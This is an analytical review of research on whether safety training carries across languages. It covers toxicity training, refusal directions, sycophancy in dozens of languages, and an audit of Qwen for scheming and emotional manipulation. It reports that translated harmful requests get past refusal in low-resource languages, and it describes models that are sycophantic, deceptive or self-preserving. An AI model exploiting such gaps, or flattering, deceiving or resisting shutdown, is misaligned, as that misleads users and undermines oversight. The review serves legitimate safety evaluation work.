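A model that wrote nonsense would also score well on toxicity, so the quality of the text matters. After training, the continuations were somewhat less fluent and, for most models, less varied. Some of this loss of fluency may come from the test itself, since a polite continuation of an abusive prompt is unnatural. The larger BLOOM model did about as well as before training on tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, the four languages tested.

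### How the toxicity training crossed over

Li and colleagues looked at mGPT's neurons to find out why English data had worked in other languages. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. When active, it adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, which makes certain tokens more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell toxic English comments from harmless ones by the model's activations. They picked the 100 neurons whose added patterns best matched the pattern the probe had learned to associate with toxicity, and found that 36 of them were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

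Several of the 36 neurons promoted words on one theme in many languages. One raised the probability of sexual words in English, Russian, German and French, among others. The neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages, and their activity fell in all of those languages after the English training. Turning down these 36 neurons by hand, out of 196,608 in the model, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This changed what the model wrote in every language tested, which is causal evidence that the languages share these neurons and that the neurons affect the model's output.

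DPO may not work mainly by quieting such neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined four other models before and after DPO. In each model as it was before DPO, they set only the toxic neurons to their activity levels after training. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts spread across all the neurons, a little over half of which reduced toxicity while the others increased it. Yang and colleagues did not test mGPT or other languages, so Li and colleagues' account could still hold for their model. But that account is less secure than the transfer itself, which Li and colleagues measured in the models' output.

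Li and colleagues also found a way to predict how far the training would carry over. They took 200 toxic prompts in English and in each other language, and recorded the activations each prompt produced in mGPT. For each foreign prompt, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar activations was its translation. The share of correct matches, called sentence-retrieval accuracy, measures how similarly the model represents the two languages. Across languages, it had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. For three of the other models, the correlation was 0.59, 0.66 and 0.78.

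Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions, but they also had the least text in mGPT's training data, and the first three do not use the Latin alphabet. The correlation therefore does not show that aligned representations cause the transfer. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), which used ordinary fine-tuning on the Aya models, found that transfer correlated with script similarity and with a language's share of the pretraining text. Whatever the cause, a developer could use a retrieval test, which takes little compute, to estimate where English training is likely to fall short.

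The success has two limits. Li and colleagues could not test Yoruba or Amharic because the automatic scorer supported only languages with a fair amount of available text. Other ways of reducing toxicity may also not transfer. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested methods that alter selected parts of a model directly. Edits made with English data protected most models much less well against attacks translated into other languages, with one combination of model and method as the main exception. That study measured defence against deliberate attacks rather than how often a model drifts into abuse, so the different test, as well as the different method, may explain some of the difference in results.

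### Refusal: a shared direction and a blurred boundary

The researchers who study refusal usually describe it as a direction. A model's activations at a given point can be treated as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, took the average activations for harmful requests in a language and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

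$$\mathbf{r}_L = \frac{1}{|H_L|}\sum_{x \in H_L}\mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B_L|}\sum_{x \in B_L}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here *H_L* is a set of harmful requests in language *L*, *B_L* is a set of harmless ones, and **h**(*x*) is the list of activations that request *x* produces at a fixed layer and position. The refusal direction, **r***_L*, points from the average activations for harmless requests to the average activations for harmful ones.

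Wang and colleagues translated English requests into 13 other languages, from German and Chinese to Thai and Yoruba, and computed the direction in each. The directions were approximately parallel across languages. When the researchers added the English direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the model stopped complying with harmful requests in most of the languages. In Yoruba, its compliance fell from 58 to 28 per cent. Directions computed from German and Thai worked about as well. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also identifies individual neurons that affect refusal in both English and other languages.

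Even if two languages share a refusal direction, refusal does not transfer completely, because the direction shows only which way harmful requests differ from harmless ones, not how far apart they are. Suppose a model has just two activations and refuses whenever the first exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests average (9, 3) and harmless ones (1, 3), so the refusal direction is (8, 0). In a second language the averages are (4, 7) and (1, 7), so the direction is (3, 0), which is parallel to the English one. If individual requests scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2, the model would fail to refuse about 2 per cent of harmful requests in English and about 69 per cent in the second language.

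Wang and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests with the silhouette score. For each request, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to requests of the same kind and *b* is the average distance to requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means the two groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Yoruba | Chinese |
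|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

English has the highest score for every model. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why translated requests get past refusal, and they found that the harmful requests that got past it lay between the two groups. They did not test why the separation is weaker in other languages. Scarce text cannot be the whole reason, since German is plentiful online and still scores less than half as much as English in Llama. German more likely scores lower because the examples that taught the model which requests to refuse were mostly in English. The gap is much smaller in Gemma, perhaps because its developer trained it differently, but both explanations are guesses.

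The silhouette score also predicts behaviour imperfectly. Llama scored higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4 per cent in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that cluster tightly but lie too close to the harmless ones.

One step in the method may also have favoured agreement between languages. Before computing each direction, the researchers discarded harmful requests that the model showed no inclination to refuse, which would have removed many of the Yoruba ones. The finding therefore suggests that when a model does refuse in another language, it uses much the same internal mechanism as in English. It doesn't show that harmful requests in that language usually activate that mechanism.

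### The case that the transfer is an illusion

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, argue that in some languages they hardly ever do. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. The native speakers also wrote a localised version of each question, in words that people in their community would naturally use. The researchers then asked how much of the English refusal direction appeared in each language:

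$$\text{retained component} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_L}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}} \times 100$$

In the invented two-activation model, the second language retains 3/8 (37.5 per cent) of the English direction. A language whose direction was (0.4, 6) would retain only 5 per cent. Its activations for harmful and harmless requests would be far apart, but in a direction almost unrelated to refusal.

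Oppong and colleagues measured three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the same versions of Llama and Qwen that Wang and colleagues used. Literal translations retained less than 10 per cent of the English direction in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. In six of those 11, the figure was negative, meaning harmful questions lay slightly further from refusal than harmless ones. Swahili in Llama was the exception, retaining 27 per cent. Native speakers who read the models' answers also judged Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili.

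The localised questions behaved much like the literal ones. Within each language, the directions for the two kinds of question were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode what the questions mean but don't pass it to the refusal mechanism. In terms of the three links, this is a failure of sharing rather than recognition.

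The evidence for that reading is weaker than the numbers make it look. The harmful questions came from one data set and the harmless sentences from four others, one each for English, Twi and Amharic and one shared by Hausa and Swahili. The difference between the averages therefore reflects the style and subject of the sources as well as harmfulness. That could lower the match with English, and it could also explain why the literal and localised directions are so alike, since the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both.

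The models also may not have understood the questions. The native speakers rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages and Qwen's as inconsistent. Qwen answered a Twi question in French, guessing that the language was Wolof, and Mistral answered an Amharic one with strings that are not Amharic words. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as a case of a model that understood and complied anyway, but the native speaker who reviewed that example noted that Mistral did not understand the literal question and had only a limited understanding of the localised one. The models assigned stock refusal phrases a probability of only about 1 per cent on average, but a model that writes poor Twi would give them a low probability whether or not it had noticed the harm.

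Oppong and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their evidence correlational and note that the output was poor, that the models split Amharic words into fragments, and that developers had not trained these models for safety in African languages.

### Do the languages explain the disagreement?

The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Both tested two of the same models, so the models can't explain it, but English is the only language they share. Most of the languages that Wang and colleagues tested have plenty of text, and they warn that their results may not extend to languages with extremely little. Refusal was weakest in Yoruba, the language they tested that is closest to the African languages in the other study.

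A third study, *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), paired 385 harmful English requests with harmless ones of matching length and structure, and translated all of them into 17 languages. Because the requests in each pair match, differences in style between sources cannot explain the results. Using three models, the study trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each language. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

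For languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, the probes scored at least 0.85, even though the models often complied with harmful requests. The models represented the harm, but the signal along the refusal direction was too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' scores fell towards chance in the later layers. Those layers no longer contained a usable representation of harm, so a shared refusal mechanism had nothing to act on.

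| Languages | Recognition of harm | Signal along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, German, Chinese | Strong | Usually strong enough to trigger refusal |
| Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi | Strong | Often too weak |
| Yoruba, Zulu | Close to chance in later layers | Close to zero |

The pattern supports Wang and colleagues on languages with ample text, where one direction in the model's activations mostly controls refusal. It also supports Oppong and colleagues' broader claim that refusal fails to transfer to languages with very little text, but not their explanation. In the languages with the least text, the model probably fails to recognise that a request is harmful.

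Ifebi and colleagues relied on Google Translate, so some of the collapse in Yoruba and Zulu may come from garbled requests. They also adjusted their main refusal direction partly to make it work across languages, which makes its transfer look stronger than it otherwise would. They disagree with Oppong and colleagues about Swahili, finding almost no separation along the refusal direction for any model, including the version of Llama in which Oppong and colleagues found their one clear case of transfer. Differences in the prompts or in the layers examined might explain this. A fair test would apply both methods to the same matched pairs of prompts, translated by native speakers.

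### What this implies for manipulation

These experiments measured toxicity and refusal, so everything they suggest about manipulation is inference, and it points in both directions.

One argument for transfer is that manipulation, like toxicity, is a property of what the model itself writes. Refusing a harmful request also requires the model to detect harm in the user's words, and in languages with little training text the failure can begin there. But a model that cannot represent guilt as a means of pressure in Hindi is also less likely to write an effective guilt trip in Hindi, so it may have less skill at manipulation in the languages where it fails to recognise it. If Hindi and English share a concept of pressuring someone through guilt, as they seem to share concepts as basic as largeness, English training that weakened the model's use of that concept should weaken it in both languages.

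The gap in this argument is that a model could repeat a stock Hindi sales line without representing its effect on the reader, just as people repeat slogans without thinking about them. Restraint tied to the concept of manipulation would not prevent that.

Training against manipulation may transfer less well than training against toxicity, because toxicity is unusually easy to identify by particular words. Yang and colleagues found that the tokens most closely matching their toxicity probes were mostly obscenities. A model can therefore satisfy much of its toxicity training by avoiding certain words, and the translations of a swear word seem to have similar representations inside the model. Few words mark a sentence as manipulative in the same way. For example, "This price disappears at midnight" contains nothing offensive in any language.

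One of the 36 neurons that Li and colleagues identified in mGPT promoted fragments of words such as "manipulate", "propaganda" and "fraud" in both Russian and English. But those are words for accusing somebody of manipulation. A chatbot can pressure a subscriber to keep paying without using them, so suppressing that neuron would be unlikely to stop it from inventing a deadline.

Manipulation also depends on context, since the line about midnight is fair if it is true. To show the right restraint, the model has to compare what it is about to write with what it knows about the price, and the training has to affect that comparison. A test that scores 20-token continuations for offensive content cannot show whether such training transfers. English training could fail to teach this restraint even in English, and then there would be nothing to carry over.

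The objection doesn't apply equally to all eight manipulative cues. Othering and maligning, which blames an out-group, overlaps with toxic language and often uses hostile words, so it seems most likely to follow the pattern that Li and colleagues found. False promises and false urgency depend most on facts, so the toxicity result is least informative about them. Guilt and fear fall in between because their emotional vocabulary is also common in sincere conversation. Overall, the evidence makes partial transfer more likely than none in languages that have plenty of text and that the model represents much as it does English. It gives little reason to expect the restraint to hold in Yoruba or Twi.

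### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could repeat the toxicity experiment with manipulation in place of toxicity. They would write several thousand English pairs, each with a fair reply and a manipulative reply to the same user. The two replies would match in length, warmth and vocabulary, so that the model could not pass by avoiding certain words. One copy of a model would train on these pairs. A second copy would train on English pairs unrelated to manipulation, to show how much any preference training changes the model's style. A third would train on manipulation pairs in the test language, to show how much improvement was possible there.

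Native speakers would write the test conversations in, say, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and would count manipulative cues without knowing which copy produced each reply. They would also record whether each reply made sense, so that a garbled answer would not count as a non-manipulative one. Suppose that in Hindi 38 per cent of the second copy's replies contained a cue, against 20 per cent for the copy trained on English manipulation pairs and 8 per cent for the one trained in Hindi. English training would then have reduced the rate by 18 points, which is 60 per cent of the 30-point reduction from Hindi training.

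Half the conversations should depend on a fact, such as whether the price really rises at midnight, and the model should be marked down for hiding a true deadline as well as for inventing a false one. If training against manipulation carries over as training against toxicity does, the rate of manipulation should fall in both halves of the test, in every language that the model represents much as it does English. If the objection about words and context is right, the rate should fall mainly where the manipulation shows in the wording, and the model should still invent deadlines in Hindi even if it stops doing so in English.

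## Do models give in to users more in some languages than in others?

Models give in to users more in some languages than in others, but they do not always give in least in English. Researchers have measured this tendency, called sycophancy, in dozens of languages, far more than they have for manipulation. Sycophancy is also useful evidence on whether training carries over between languages, because preference training can itself cause it. If the people who compare pairs of replies slightly favour the one that agrees with the user, methods such as DPO teach the model to agree even when the user is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. Developers therefore have to train against a habit that their own methods encourage, and if they do so mostly in English, the habit might persist in other languages.

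A sycophantic model follows the user's own leaning instead of pressing her towards a goal, so what follows is only indirect evidence about manipulation.

### Six models in 38 languages

The largest study, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, June 2026), tested six open models with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. It used 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, in which a user voices an opinion and invites agreement. In one, the user has started eating only meat and suggests that plants are mostly toxic. Translations into 37 other languages brought the total to 188,100 cases per model, or about 1.13 million in all.

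The models did not write replies. For each prompt *x*, the researchers supplied two fixed answers, one agreeing with the user (*y_syc*) and one not (*y_non*), and computed how probable the model found each:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\log P(t_1 \mid x) + \log P(t_2 \mid x, t_1) + \dots + \log P(t_N \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{N-1})}{N}$$

Here *t*₁ to *t_N* are the tokens of the answer, and *P* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. *S* is the average log-probability per token. A case counts as sycophantic if *S*(*x*, *y_syc*) is greater than *S*(*x*, *y_non*), and the sycophancy rate is the share of such cases. Shah and colleagues used this forced choice because small models write so badly in languages such as Khmer that a reader could not tell agreement from nonsense.

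The study's languages fall into three tiers: 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and five "zero-shot", meaning almost absent from instruction-tuning data (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia). The table gives the sycophancy rate in each tier, in per cent, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | Gap, high-resource to zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
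| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 | 13.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 18.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 29.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 | 36.4 |

Every model gave in to users more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, however, had almost no gap between the high- and low-resource tiers. Most of the low-resource languages are spoken in India, and Sarvam-M's developers built it for Indian languages. Shah and colleagues attribute the small gap to the two models' tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and training data, rather than their size.

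The gap was also about the same on harmless and dangerous topics. For Qwen it was 18.2 points on neutral topics, such as diet and entertainment, and 19.8 on safety-critical ones, such as planning a crime. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in neglected languages.

Equal gaps don't support that conclusion. Suppose a model agrees with 15 per cent of dangerous prompts and 25 per cent of harmless ones in English, and with 35 and 45 per cent in Lao. The gap between the languages is 20 points for both kinds of prompt, but in each language the model still agrees with dangerous prompts 10 points less often than with harmless ones. The absolute rates are more worrying. Several models chose the agreeing answer in over 70 per cent of safety-critical cases in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

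### How much of the gap comes from the metric?

In a forced choice, a model doesn't have to write in the language, but it still has to understand it. A model that didn't understand a Burmese prompt would, without other biases, pick the agreeing answer about half the time. Four of the six models had zero-shot rates between 45 and 57 per cent, so much of the rise could come from guessing rather than a stronger tendency to please users. Guessing cannot explain rates above 70 per cent, but a bias in the score could.

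Averaging over tokens could introduce a bias. Tokenizers have few whole words from neglected languages in their vocabulary, so they break the words into fragments. The first fragment of a word is the hardest to predict, and the rest are often easy to predict from it. Extra fragments can therefore lengthen an answer without making it much less probable, which raises its average probability per token. In this invented example, the model gives each answer the same probability in languages A and B, but the tokenizer splits the words differently.

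| | Agreeing answer | Disagreeing answer | Metric's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the whole answer | −12 | −10 | |
| Language A: tokens, average | 4 tokens, −3.0 | 4 tokens, −2.5 | Disagreeing |
| Language B: tokens, average | 8 tokens, −1.5 | 5 tokens, −2.0 | Agreeing |

In both languages the model gives the disagreeing answer about seven times the probability of the agreeing one, yet it counts as sycophantic in language B. The result changes only because the tokenizer splits the agreeing answer into smaller pieces than the disagreeing one. If it had doubled the number of tokens in both answers, their order would have stayed the same.

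Uneven splitting of words could plausibly affect these results. In the examples Shah and colleagues print, the agreeing answer tends to repeat more of the user's words, while the other answer more often rephrases them or opens with a stock phrase. Language models easily predict words that have just appeared in the text, and once they start copying a long word, they predict the remaining pieces with near certainty. This would favour the agreeing answer most in languages whose words are split into the most pieces. Shah and colleagues report no check on the length of the two answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

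It also weakens their explanation of the gap. They find that tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, correlates strongly with sycophancy in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. They think splitting words into many tokens blurs the meaning, so the restraint learned in training fails to trigger, and they call the better results of Gemma and Sarvam-M causal evidence for this. But fertility could raise the score through the averaging alone, and languages with high fertility also tend to have little training text. The measure is also flawed because it counts any text between two spaces as one word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not put spaces between all their words, so a "word" in those languages can be a whole phrase.

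Shah and colleagues also fitted a regression to the 38 languages' rates and found that resource tier, language family and script together explained much more of the variation than resource tier alone. However, 13 of the 18 scripts are each used by only one language in the sample, and a separate term for such a script can fit that language's rate exactly. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that script matters.

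Two features of the test material add to the uncertainty. First, the disagreeing answer is sometimes a refusal, as when a user plans to evade tax, and sometimes a balanced correction, as with the meat diet. On dangerous topics, part of the gap may therefore reflect models' known failure to refuse reliably in low-resource languages. Second, different translation systems handled different languages. NLLB handled 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and none of the high-resource ones, so comparing these tiers partly compares translation systems. Two annotators per language checked the translations and agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time, but that figure does not measure how many translations they approved.

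The study includes no frontier model, because closed models do not give outsiders the probabilities needed to compute the metric. Shah and colleagues defend testing small open models on the grounds that people with poor internet connections can run them on their own devices. This is a good reason to test them, but the results may not apply to the leading chatbots.

### Not knowing and giving in

When a model accepts a false claim in Lao, it may be abandoning a correct answer, or it may never have had one. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, October 2026) separated these cases by testing each question twice. The model first answered a multiple-choice question in the language being tested. The user then objected without proposing another answer, either by saying the answer was incorrect, claiming that most people disagreed, expressing doubt,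 or adding that a second look would mean a lot.

Pokharel and Agrawal used 100 questions from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 100 from Global MMLU (exam subjects), in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA cases in each category.

| First answer | After the objection | Their name for it | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
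|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeps it | Robust | 24.5 | 40.8 | 60.5 |
| Right | Changes it | True sycophancy | 23.4 | 22.9 | 16.5 |
| Wrong | Keeps it | Honest uncertainty | 11.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Wrong | Changes it | Uninformed deference | 41.2 | 26.9 | 14.7 |

A test that counted every changed answer as sycophancy would mix the second and fourth rows. Across the three models and two question sets, 43 to 64 per cent of the changes came on questions the model had first got wrong. In about 40 to 45 per cent of those cases, the model switched to the right answer, so the user's objection had helped.

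Pokharel and Agrawal calculated a rate of true sycophancy, the share of initially right answers that a model gave up. On both question sets, every model had a higher rate in English than its average across the other five languages. The difference was large for Qwen, but for Llama and GPT it was 2 to 5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. On TruthfulQA, Qwen gave up 64 per cent of its right answers in English and 10 per cent in Japanese, although it scored best in English and worst in Japanese.

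Some right answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses, which a model should give up more easily when a user objects. Llama got 44 per cent of the Global MMLU questions right in Japanese and 63 per cent in English. If it picked at random among the four options whenever it couldn't work out the answer, about 42 per cent of its right answers in Japanese were lucky guesses, against 20 per cent in English. Guessing should therefore make models look more sycophantic in their weaker languages, yet Llama gave up 51 per cent of its right answers in Japanese and 68 per cent in English. It is unclear why the models gave in less in Japanese. They may have resisted the pressure better, or responded less to objections phrased in Japanese.

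So English has no advantage among questions that these models can answer. But all six languages belong to the high-resource tier in the study by Shah and colleagues, so the result cannot show how much of the gap of 11 to 36 points would remain on such questions in Khmer or Lao. Much of it probably would not, because models know less in those languages and so have fewer right answers to abandon. Repeating the two-step test in those languages would show how much remains.

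Prompting the models to reason before answering reduced true sycophancy in all three. An instruction to reason briefly in English cut it by 16 to 34 points, and an instruction in the user's own language to think step by step cut it by 13 to 33 points, so most of the benefit came from reasoning rather than from switching to English. Telling the models not to change an answer just because someone disagrees helped Qwen and GPT but did little for Llama.

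Training can also target sycophancy directly. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, trained models to choose between asking for clarification, going along with the user and contradicting the user. A simulated user sometimes planted a belief. The reward fell if the model adopted that belief, or if it contradicted a user who had planted none, so the model could not succeed by contradicting everyone. They tested three models in 11 languages and report less sycophancy with no loss of performance.

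### Agreement with opinions

Sycophancy is harder to identify on matters of opinion, because there is no right answer for the model to abandon. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three small commercial models on 353 opinions about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change, taken from tweets. The researchers told each model, in six languages, that a friend held the opinion and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o classified the replies. The models gave these answers in English and Arabic.

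| Model | Language | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Agreement where it took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | English | 11 | 14 | 328 | 44% |
| | Arabic | 73 | 96 | 184 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 63 | 39 | 251 | 62% |
| | Arabic | 160 | 0 | 193 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | English | 39 | 219 | 95 | 15% |
| | Arabic | 126 | 195 | 32 | 39% |

Aldahlawi and colleagues interpret the higher agreement in Arabic as a sign that developers' measures against sycophancy work best in English. Their counts support this for GPT-4o mini, which never disagreed in Arabic, but fit poorly for Claude. Claude agreed with nearly seven times as many opinions in Arabic as in English, but it also disagreed with nearly seven times as many, so it was less neutral without being more inclined to side with the friend.

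The amount of text in a language doesn't explain the pattern either. Gemini agreed with 43 per cent of the opinions in French, 35 per cent in Spanish and 2 per cent in Portuguese, three closely related languages with plenty of text. Some of this variation may come from the prompts, which GPT-4o translated. In the example Aldahlawi and colleagues print, the Spanish version leaves out the question asking for the model's stance.

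Another problem is that the opinion is a friend's, not the user's. Claude was counted as agreeing when it endorsed equal rights for men and women, which it would presumably do whoever raised the subject. If a model agrees with an opinion only in Arabic or only in Chinese, it may be reproducing a view common in its training text in that language. Aldahlawi and colleagues themselves suggest that conservative views in the Arabic and Chinese data explain many such cases. A test could distinguish a model's own leaning from deference by presenting both each opinion and its opposite. A model that agreed with both would be sycophantic.

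*Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, 2026) found statistically significant differences in sycophancy even within a single language, between regional variants of Spanish and of Portuguese. Some models deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to a claim of expertise. But each model family had its own subjects on which it was more sycophantic, and these stayed largely the same across languages.

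### Corrections that users miss

A model can object to a false claim so gently that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The prompts placed false statements inside ordinary requests, such as a student asking for search terms on a false claim she heard from a friend. In earlier work, Shah and colleagues found more sycophancy outside English, but Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) found that models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English.

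The researchers labelled individual phrases as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. Across all languages, 65.3 per cent of replies to these requests contained some pushback, and 29.4 per cent mixed pushback with praise or confirmation. Most of the Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. For five of the seven models, Hindi replies also contained the most praise. Research on politeness reports that praise is more restrained in South Asia than in the United States, so the models were not simply following local custom. Greater flattery may also make it easier for a model to win Hindi speakers' trust.

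A language model did the labelling. Its agreement with native speakers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.78 in English and 0.67 in Yoruba, so some of the differences between languages may come from labelling errors.

The researchers then tested whether people noticed the corrections by showing model replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of the false statements before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit refutation, only 47 per cent of the English speakers' final ratings marked the statement as inaccurate, compared with 29 per cent after indirect pushback.

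Chinese speakers responded differently, significantly changing their beliefs only when a reply first affirmed the statement and then objected to it indirectly. This finding needs to be replicated because the study had roughly 25 people for each combination of language and type of reply, and the Chinese speakers were more educated than the others. If it holds, the same reply could correct a Chinese speaker but leave an English speaker misinformed, and a grader who applied English norms would mark it as sycophantic in both languages.

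## Do models manipulate more in languages other than English?

One published audit found that a language model manipulated people more in Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese than in English or Chinese. It is the most direct test so far, but it covered one model and few scenarios, and another language model did all the grading. A grader that makes more mistakes in Vietnamese than in English could produce the same gap even if the tested model behaved identically in both. The other studies that compare languages concern deception, or groups of models talking to each other, and they disagree on whether models behave worse in English or in other languages. Nobody appears to have published a multilingual version of DarkBench, and Akbulut and colleagues report their manipulation results by country, not by language.

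### The audit of Qwen in six languages

In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) audited Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. They counted emotional manipulation as one of five signs of scheming. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which language models test another language model, and adapted it to six languages.

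| Role | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Translates the instructions for the scenarios and for the auditor |
| Auditor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sets up a scenario and talks to the target for several turns, trying to draw out bad behaviour |
| Target | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Replies, under an instruction to use only the test language |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reads the transcript and scores each behaviour from 1 to 10 |

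If the scenario were the meal-planning subscription, the auditor would tell Qwen that it was the company's assistant and then write to it in Vietnamese as a customer who wanted to leave. It could invent a tool for looking up her account and make up whatever the tool returned. After several turns, the judge would score the conversation for emotional manipulation, with 1 meaning that it saw none. These were the average scores:

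| | English | Chinese | Portuguese | Spanish | Arabic | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.611 | 1.889 | 2.278 | 2.556 | 2.611 | 2.833 |

All six averages are near the bottom of the scale, so the judge found mild or occasional manipulation in every language, including English. It found somewhat more in the languages other than English and Chinese.

### What the headline figure contains

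Truong and colleagues' main result is that scores were 34.2 per cent higher in the other four languages, which they class as low-resource, than in English and Chinese. That figure averages all five behaviours, but recalculating it from their table shows that some contribute more than others.

| Behaviour | English and Chinese | Other four languages | Gap in points | Gap in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
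| Emotional manipulation | 1.75 | 2.57 | 0.82 | 47 |
| Self-preservation | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.85 | 185 |
| Self-serving bias | 2.00 | 2.17 | 0.17 | 8 |
| Deception toward the user | 2.22 | 2.58 | 0.36 | 16 |
| Encouraging a user's delusion | 3.36 | 3.69 | 0.33 | 10 |
| All five | 2.07 | 2.77 | 0.71 | 34 |
| All except self-preservation | 2.33 | 2.75 | 0.42 | 18 |

Self-preservation (a model protecting its own continued operation) accounts for about half of the overall gap, which falls to 18 per cent without it. It also has the least bearing on how a chatbot treats a customer. Arabic scored 1.000 on self-preservation, the same as English and Chinese, so the gap on this behaviour comes entirely from Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The gap for emotional manipulation, which matters most here, is larger than the overall gap.

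Percentages are a poor way to express these differences because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0. If a score of 1 means no manipulation, one could reasonably subtract 1 from both averages, and the 47 per cent gap would become 109 per cent. The difference is 0.82 points on a ten-point scale either way.

The way Truong and colleagues selected scenarios also enlarges the gap. For each behaviour, they kept only the scenarios that scored above 1 in at least one language, which left out every scenario in which Qwen behaved well in all six. Suppose they kept 18 of 54 scenarios for emotional manipulation and the other 36 scored 1 in every language. Over all 54, the averages would be 1.25 and 1.52, a gap of 0.27 points instead of 0.82. The rule can't create a gap where none exists, because it doesn't favour any language.

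The paper doesn't report the number of scenarios, but 18 is plausible for emotional manipulation. Every average there is a whole number of eighteenths (English is 29/18 and Vietnamese 51/18), as it would be with 18 scenarios or a multiple of 18. The averages for self-preservation fit as few as five scenarios. If there were 18, one conversation that scored 10 instead of 1 would raise a language's average by half a point, and two would account for more than the whole difference between English and Portuguese.

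Truong and colleagues ran a permutation test, which reshuffles the scores at random to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. It gave a probability of 1.9 per cent, or 3.9 per cent counting gaps in either direction. But they shuffled the scores for each combination of language and behaviour as though they were independent, when the five scores for Vietnamese, for example, all come from the same translator, auditor and judge working in Vietnamese. A stricter test would shuffle whole languages. There are only 15 ways to pick two languages out of six, so English and Chinese would have the two lowest scores one time in 15, or 6.7 per cent, even if resources made no difference. With six languages, the stricter test could not give a probability lower than that.

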